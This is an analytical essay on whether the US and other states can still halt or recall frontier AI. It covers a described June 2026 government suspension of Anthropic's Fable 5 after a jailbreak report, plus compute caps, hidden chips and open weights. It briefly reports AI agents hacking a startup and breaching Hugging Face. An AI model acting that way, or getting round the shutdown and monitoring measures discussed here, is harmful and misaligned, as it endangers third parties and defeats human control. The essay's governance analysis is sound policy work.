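4. AI companies use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which brings them more wealth. Governments may meanwhile use AI to influence what citizens believe, making it harder for people to organise against any of this.

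Kulveit and colleagues think officials could lose much of their reason to listen to citizens, even if every AI system did what its designers intended. Citizens might still have the vote and want a dangerous system switched off, yet have little influence over the decision.

AI might not replace labour in this way. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread through the economy over decades and people to spend a growing share of their work controlling it. If they are right, governments would still depend on workers. Either way, the shift of income in the second step is a forecast, so it can't explain why Congress has not yet passed a law.

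Researchers also dispute whether governments that don't need their citizens' taxes stop listening to them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares a future AI economy to states that depend on oil revenue. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found in 2011 that oil had not made them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appears only after the 1970s, when governments took control of their oil industries. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may offer some protection. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and army, whereas in the hypothesized AI economy a state could do without them.

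The political influence of pensioners suggests another weakness in the argument. Pensioners can't strike, and they pay little tax on wages, but politicians court them because they vote. Voting can give people power even when they have little economic usefulness, as long as those in charge hold elections honestly and accept the results.

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice what was happening and stop it. They answer that the usual remedies fail together. For example, people might use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that gain from replacing workers would by then be influencing the state. That seems plausible late in the process but less convincing early on, when voters still have most of their power and can see their jobs at risk.

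### Fear of falling behind

Even a government that answers to its voters may refuse to limit AI if it expects another country to keep developing it. President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Barnett agrees that a state slowing down alone risks falling behind, and concludes that lasting restraint needs an agreement that each side can verify.

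A simple calculation shows what checking contributes. Let q be the chance that the rival keeps its word. If it does, a government that also complies avoids a dangerous race, which is worth B. If the rival cheats, the complying government falls behind, at a cost of F. It is better off complying when

q × B > (1 − q) × F, or equivalently q > F / (B + F)

If B were 20 and F were 30, both invented values, a government would have to be more than 60% sure that its rival would comply. If new evidence of danger raised B to 90, that threshold would fall to 25%. Inspections help by raising q, the government's confidence that its rival will comply.

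Some governments may expect to gain by racing while a rival holds back. No amount of trust in the rival would persuade them to restrain themselves, so they would have to fear punishment. Barnett therefore thinks an agreement would need credible deterrence, including military force in extreme cases. He adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies would probably also enforce the rules on other states.

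Inspections are also politically difficult. To prove that it is complying, even a state that has broken no limits may have to give inspectors access to military data centres and classified research programmes, and either side may refuse.

Barnett's counterexample is START, the series of treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He thinks today's leaders are unlikely to accept something similar for AI, but might if they saw it as the only way to avoid a catastrophic race. START shows that distrust alone doesn't rule out inspections, but agreement can take years. Negotiators began work on the first treaty in 1982, and leaders signed it in 1991. Cooperation can also lapse, as it did when Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. Copies of an AI model are also harder to count than missiles.

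Governments don't always put the AI race first. The US administration rejects a slowdown for fear of China, but by May 2026 its Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the model concerned.

### A law that nobody enforced

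Rivalry with China has also pushed Congress to adopt a limit, but what followed shows that a law can achieve little without the executive's support. In April 2024 Congress voted to ban the video app TikTok from US app stores and hosting services unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Senate passed the measure 79–18 as part of a larger package, and President Biden signed it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before the ban took effect.

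TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025 under a law that banned the app unless ByteDance sold it. On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed a single 90-day extension if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well under way. Trump had not certified this when he ordered the pause, and he renewed it several times. Apple and Google, which faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user, put the app back in their stores in February after the attorney general assured them that they would not be prosecuted. ByteDance handed most of the US business to a joint venture in January 2026, a year after the deadline.

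The TikTok law got through the first three of the six steps from danger to shutdown and failed at the fourth. The app had about 170 million American users, and the new president had credited it with helping him win young voters. Still, the threat of enforcement probably helped bring about the sale.

The law was weak partly because only the attorney general could sue for the penalties. A law that state governments could also enforce would be harder for one president to suspend. The fight over pre-emption is therefore more important than it looks, because state laws provide a second set of enforcers.

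### The backlash

AI's rapid spread has also turned many people against it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Neither party is widely trusted on the issue, and 39% of adults said neither could be trusted to handle it well.

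Voters acted on these worries in November. One exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local measures restricting data centres. These limits are binding, but they target buildings and their demand for water and electricity more than dangerous models.

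People who support limits on AI in general may stop supporting them if they lose a product they find useful. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which 57% said AI was bad for society but 50% said it was good for them personally. People who hold both views might well support a law on frontier developers and still be angry if their own assistant disappeared.

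Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The suits concern harm to consumers rather than loss of control, but the states needed no new federal law to bring them.

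Pressure also comes from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed letting the government block risky training and requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

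So far the companies have accepted mostly voluntary commitments. On 29 September the heads of six leading firms signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Infobae reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that found it too costly could withdraw without breaking any law.

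### The proposals before Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
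| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Compliance with federal safety standards |

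The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities, and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but point to its slow start. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed the act in the middle of 2027, those measures would take effect around the end of 2028.

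Some other bills go further. According to *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world* (Kyler, 2026), the AI Kill Switch Act, from one Democrat and one Republican, would require developers to build effective shutdown mechanisms and would let the Department of Homeland Security order their use. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to ban artificial superintelligence permanently.

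### How close the political threshold is

The absence of a federal law does not show that the United States has crossed the political threshold, because many legislators are not yet convinced that the evidence of danger is strong. An accident could change enough votes to get past a filibuster or a veto.

Proposals for federal regulation grew stronger during 2026, and one of the industry's best-funded committees found that some of its own candidates favoured regulation, so political will does not seem to be steadily declining. Barnett considers company influence and states' refusal of inspections reversible, but he thinks dependence on AI would be difficult to undo. The United States therefore still seems some way from the point at which it could no longer adopt a law that lets officials halt a single dangerous model.

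Enforcement is a weaker point because all three frontier bills give their main powers to a department that answers to the president. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. A president who believed that could leave a new law unenforced for years, although the next president could start enforcing it if the AI system could still be stopped.

The prospects are much worse for an international ban on training more powerful systems. American voters can't secure one alone, because China would also have to accept inspections. It is doubtful that any government has ever been able to bring about such a ban, so the world may not yet have reached the point where this restriction is possible.

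## Switching off a system that its developer hosts

An AI system is easiest to restrict when its developer hosts it, because users have no copy of the weights to run once the company cuts them off. In June 2026 the US government ended users' access to two of the world's most capable models by writing to a single company.

### How a company withdraws a model

Each request to a hosted system specifies a model, and the developer's servers pass the request to machines that have that model's weights loaded. To withdraw a model, engineers change the settings so that the servers refuse requests for it. They don't have to touch the hardware, which can go on running other models.

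Switching off a model takes an extra step when a cloud partner also hosts it. When AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, began offering Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, customers could reach it in two ways. Anthropic operates one and could close it alone. Amazon runs the other, a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's documentation page *Data protection*, Amazon copies the software for running a developer's model into accounts that the developer cannot enter. Anthropic therefore had to ask AWS in June to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to AWS's notice to customers, which is reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026), which resells Claude models in its Copilot coding assistant, suspended Fable 5 the same day.

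If a developer refused to switch off its system, a government could also try ordering the cloud company that owns the machines to do it. This wouldn't work if the developer had its own data centres.

Customers may also have built the model into their own software. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to look for internal tools that called the models indirectly and to check whether any supplier was still routing requests to them.

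Withdrawing a model leaves the weights, chips and staff in place, so a company can restart it quickly. Fable 5 was working on Bedrock again the day after the government lifted its order, as Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed. Officials may be more willing to order a shutdown that they can easily reverse, but the system then stays off only as long as they are prepared to maintain the order.

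The developer can also keep running the model internally. Anthropic almost certainly did so with Fable 5 during the suspension, because it built and tested a new safeguard for the model in that time. Internal use is acceptable if the danger comes from what customers might do with a model, but not if the model itself is dangerous. According to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), an OpenAI agent hacked a technology startup in July 2026. Cutting off OpenAI's customers would not have stopped the agent, because it was still in testing.

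### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected.

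Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called senior officials on Thursday night after its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 give some help with cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat it did not specify. Anthropic did not take the models down.

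At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter and roughly a day after Amazon's call.

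Pressure to reverse the order began almost immediately. By Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), asking for his evidence, legal authority and criteria for restoring access.

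On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies, as reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He kept Fable 5 blocked and, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. A government can ration access like this only while a model is hosted. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back only for government-approved US organisations, Newsday reported.

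### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises a fuller public account by David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that it had reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. The company's attitude seems to have troubled officials as much as the flaw did. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

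In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a jailbreak. It added that probably no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling every model with a jailbreak like this one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so under a statute, through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

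The public evidence mostly supports Anthropic on the technical question. In Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models matched what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which an order to a US company could not restrict. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report's contents. If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, taking Fable 5 offline hardly reduced the danger, and p₀ − p₁ in the earlier inequality was close to zero.

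The government may have known more than it made public. Nolan cites a report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

The two sides settled on a milder restriction. According to the Reuters text in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Government testers will get early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

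Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane calls the outcome a conditional reprieve in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*.

### The legal basis

Lutnick acted under export control law, which governs what US companies may send abroad. He used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense or Energy departments either. The government had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

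US export rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt counts as a release. A user of Fable 5 sees neither its weights nor its source code, and the Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

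The government could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. However, the rules on releases to foreign nationals exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that, by the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

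Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the authority plausible but unsettled. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he points out that export law fits a model's weights better than its other parts. But a control on the weights alone would affect only the foreign employees who handle them, because ordinary users never receive them. Earlier in the year the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

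Even if the order was lawful, it did not forbid running the model. Anthropic could legally have kept serving US citizens and permanent residents, and cut them off only because it couldn't distinguish them from other users. A developer that verified its customers' citizenship or residency status could obey the same order and keep a dangerous model running for most Americans. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let officials order a shutdown directly. One of its two sponsors, Ted Lieu, also signed the June letter questioning Lutnick's authority.

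### How far the case carries over

In the spring of 2026, after Anthropic decided not to release an earlier Mythos model widely, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argued that no government could have stopped the company from releasing it. About two months later, the US government stopped the company in roughly a day, using a law that Congress had passed in 2018. The United States had clearly not crossed the political threshold after which it could no longer suspend a newly released hosted model. Officials even acted on evidence that many experts thought was too weak.

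The order also changed how other companies behaved. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers at the administration's request, according to Newsday. Sharing new models with the government in advance is officially voluntary, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not do so.

Fable 5 was only three days old when it went offline, so few organisations could have depended on it. A British member of parliament said that UK hospitals had been using it, but they can't have had time to retrain staff or abandon older methods. By contrast, the Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude models it had built into its work. Fable 5's users could also switch the same evening to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, or to a competitor's model. The cost of the shutdown, C in the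 inequality, was therefore about as low as it will ever be for a frontier model. C would be far higher for a shutdown of a long-established model, or of every leading model at once.

Anthropic resisted the request but obeyed the order. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and the company also wanted to avoid a long fight because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed those plans. A developer with less to lose might have kept its model running and challenged the order in court, where the order's weak legal basis would have helped it. A developer based in another country could have ignored the letter.

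The administration may also have moved faster because it was already in conflict with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Officials might hesitate longer before issuing a similar order against a company they are on good terms with.

The government also didn't try to keep the models off permanently. They came back after 19 days, and Rozenshtein thinks the government itself wanted a quick settlement because a prolonged ban could have shaken confidence in the whole US AI industry. To make a ban permanent, officials would have to resist that pressure for years and make sure that Anthropic and its cloud partners had deleted every copy of the weights.

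Using the power may make it less effective next time. Foreign users lost access to Fable 5 without warning, and according to Nolan, politicians in France and Britain responded by calling for AI systems that Washington cannot switch off. If their countries build such systems, a letter from the US Commerce Secretary will apply to a smaller share of the world's advanced models.

The order worked because, as far as is known, only Anthropic and its cloud partners had the weights. If someone had stolen them, or if Anthropic had published them as some developers do, Lutnick's letter would have shut down only the official service, while other people kept running the same model on their own machines.

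## How copies, spare chips and cheaper training put a system beyond recall

Training a frontier model can take tens of thousands of chips, but a copy of the finished model runs on a few. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Nvidia's later H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a one-terabyte model, the size of today's top open models. The 13 chips fit in one server rack and cost about $400,000 at 2025 prices.

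Thirteen chips are much easier to hide than 25,000, so Barnett judges whether governments can still restrain AI by whether a set of rules on training would work.

### Rules that would stop training

Barnett takes the rules from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal he wrote with Scher, Abecassis and others. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China, and sets numerical limits for the ban outlined earlier. States would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Any computing power beyond the equivalent of 16 H100s would have to be kept in monitored data centres. Officials would also track new chips and forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or violations harder to detect. They would check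 on other states through inspections, intelligence and interviews with researchers.

The cap is low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴. Under the cap, developers could not train a new model on that scale.

The cap and the 16-chip allowance are designed to work together. Someone who stays within the allowance can run a large model but can't train one in any reasonable time. Even at an optimistic 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per H100, 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations and about 200 years to reach 10²⁶.

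*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls the equipment, laws and institutions needed for such a halt an "Off Switch", which nobody has built. Scher and colleagues think their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, but that states lack the political will. On their account, the world has not yet passed the technical threshold beyond which it could no longer ban the training of more powerful systems. Several trends are bringing that threshold closer.

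### Chips that inspectors cannot find

Most AI computing power is still easy to locate because, as Barnett notes, the vast majority of it is in relatively few large data centres. He adds that a small number of factories make virtually all the most advanced chips. Those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print circuits. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, so he considers it much easier to track future production than to find chips already sold.

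The chips are concentrated in large buildings, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. An agreement that covered only those companies would leave out most of the hardware. The amount to be tracked is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

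Scher and colleagues defend searching for old chips, even if these will soon be a tiny share of the total, because the danger depends on how many chips are missing. At the rate assumed above, a developer needs about 11,600 H100s to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If the world had 20 million H100s or their equivalent (an invented figure) and inspectors found 99.9% of them, the remaining 20,000 would be more than enough for that run.

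Smuggling on that scale seems possible. Barnett cites a March 2026 case in which US prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia AI chips to China. At about $31,000 a chip, that would buy 80,000 H100s, though newer chips cost more and the charge is only an allegation. Smuggled chips are especially hard to trace because they leave few of the sales and shipping records investigators normally follow.

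A state that expects a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, and one with chips in secret military sites may not want to declare them. Even a state that has declared all its chips would have to convince its rivals of that, which is difficult if it refuses inspections.

Barnett thinks hidden stockpiles are easier to deal with than chips that have spread to many owners. A government that changes its mind can open a secret facility to inspectors. Widespread ownership might be effectively irreversible, because officials would have to find each owner and persuade or compel them to cooperate. Scher and colleagues would look for missing chips using power consumption, supply records, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, but none of these is likely to reveal every small cluster.

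Finding the chips isn't enough either, as Scher and colleagues concede, because a country that still has them could expel the inspectors and start training almost at once. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might force such a country to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but everyone would lose the use of existing models in the meantime.

### Training spread over small sites

Developers normally train a model in one place because the chips constantly exchange results. Researchers are learning to train with less communication, so chips in different places can work on the same model. Barnett cites a 2026 paper on Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Its developers trained it over the internet with participants who didn't have to trust one another. The largest open models have more than ten times as many parameters, so Covenant-72B is still far from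 the frontier.

A run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would occupy more than 700 clusters of 16 chips, even if no efficiency were lost by spreading the work. Such a project would be difficult to organise and conceal. A run at the 10²⁴ cap would need only eight clusters. The 16-chip allowance therefore protects much better against a frontier-scale project than against a run that slightly exceeds the cap.

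Officials could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the number of chips allowed, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic, but each option has drawbacks. Universities and small firms own clusters of this size for ordinary reasons, and a limit of four chips, for example, would bring many more of them under inspection. Barnett adds that competent adversaries might be able to evade the traffic checks.

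### How fast training gets cheaper

Better methods and data steadily reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the time until a run k times smaller is enough is

t = ln k / ln r

For a run 100 times smaller, k is 100. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations needs 11,600 H100s. The last column of the table shows when 16 H100s would be enough to train an equally capable model in the same time.

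| Yearly fall in the compute needed | A run 100 times smaller is enough after | 16 chips are enough after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 6.0 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 3.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |

Barnett reports that published estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold. The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which put many benchmarks on a common scale and measured how much less computation later models needed for the same score. Aaron Scher's 60-fold estimate applies to matching an ability that somebody else has already reached. That is the relevant case for a state worried about imitators, but a first-time breakthrough may take longer. CNAS, a Washington think tank, had earlier projected that training costs would fall a thousandfold over five years, or roughly fourfold a year, including the effect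 of cheaper hardware.

Epoch AI's data illustrate how quickly a small training run can produce a model nearly as capable as one from a much larger run. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scores 148 on Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150, a difference within the margin of error, and Epoch roughly estimates that it took 11 times as much compute to train. The comparison is imperfect, partly because the GPT-5 estimate is speculative and later developers can learn from earlier models.

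K2.5 exceeds the proposed cap by a factor of about six. If training requirements fall sixfold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model within the cap by early 2027, or by late 2027 at the threefold rate. A fixed cap would therefore allow more capable models each year, and states would have to keep lowering it or stop the research that lowers these requirements. Scher and colleagues want to stop the research, because falling requirements would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

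Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed 7.2-fold when it appeared in 2017. That equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A similar jump during a ban could undermine the cap with little warning. Models can also become more capable by working longer on each question, which a cap on training compute doesn't limit.

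Limits on research might hold for a while because few people can do this work. Scher and colleagues put the number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough that officials could interview many of them. Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and that limits on human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

AI is already speeding up AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's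 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on. If the acceleration is real, past rates of progress probably understate future ones.

### Laws that start at 10²⁶ operations

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and many took considerably fewer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The figure makes some existing laws look badly out of date.

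California's Senate Bill 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to decide which models count as frontier models. Such a rule can miss one of the world's most capable models. McCandlish made the same point, and said that reliance on the figure had already left outside the rules an incident in which OpenAI's systems breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported the California law, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵.

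The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to identify models that pose systemic risk. Lowering a threshold tenfold helps only temporarily, because the computation needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. If it falls sixfold a year, the lower threshold offsets about 15 months of progress. If it falls threefold a year, the lower threshold offsets about 25 months.

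Until recently, analysts worried more about catching too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from similar projections that regulators would have to cope with large numbers of models or raise their thresholds over time. Raising them keeps the workload manageable but exempts more capable models. To address this, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators use the operation count as a first filter, update that filter regularly, and then test what each model can do.

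OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, but these might not solve the problem either. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, and lower is better. Kaplan replied with figures that IT之家 summarised in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, whose advantage came from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

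*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous commentator, called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. I think it is worse news for the California law than for the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, whose cap is 100 times lower. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls below the law's 10²⁶ threshold but exceeds their cap 50 times over. One reply to backslashN pointed out that Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10²⁶. Still, developers have evidently become more efficient than outsiders thought, which leaves less time before small clusters matter.

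### Models that anyone can download

Training limits come too late for a model whose weights are already public. According to the UK AI Security Institute's analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer can't recall the copies, monitor their users or repair their safeguards. Users can also remove those safeguards.

Governments have so far been able to tolerate this because open models trail the best hosted ones. Between January and May 2026 the average lag on Epoch AI's general index was four months, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private-test figure is probably the better guide to general ability.

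In the summer of 2026, AISI measured open models as four to seven months behind hosted ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It gave GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 70 short security tasks and found it about as good as hosted models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got roughly as far as a model almost seven months older. A run cost about $46, compared with $85 for the older model. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but well behind the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, at six to seven months.

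If a hosted model turns out to have a dangerous ability, the lag may give officials four to ten months before anyone can download a model that has it too. That is very little time to pass a law, and most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after Congress passed it. An American law also would not bind the Chinese companies that make many of the leading open models. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

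Open models run on so little hardware that a ban on using them would be very hard to enforce. A one-terabyte model fits on 13 H100s, which is within the 16-chip allowance, so clusters that Scher and colleagues leave alone could run it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. To stop people using a dangerous model of that size, officials would have to inspect home computers.

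### Proving that every copy is gone

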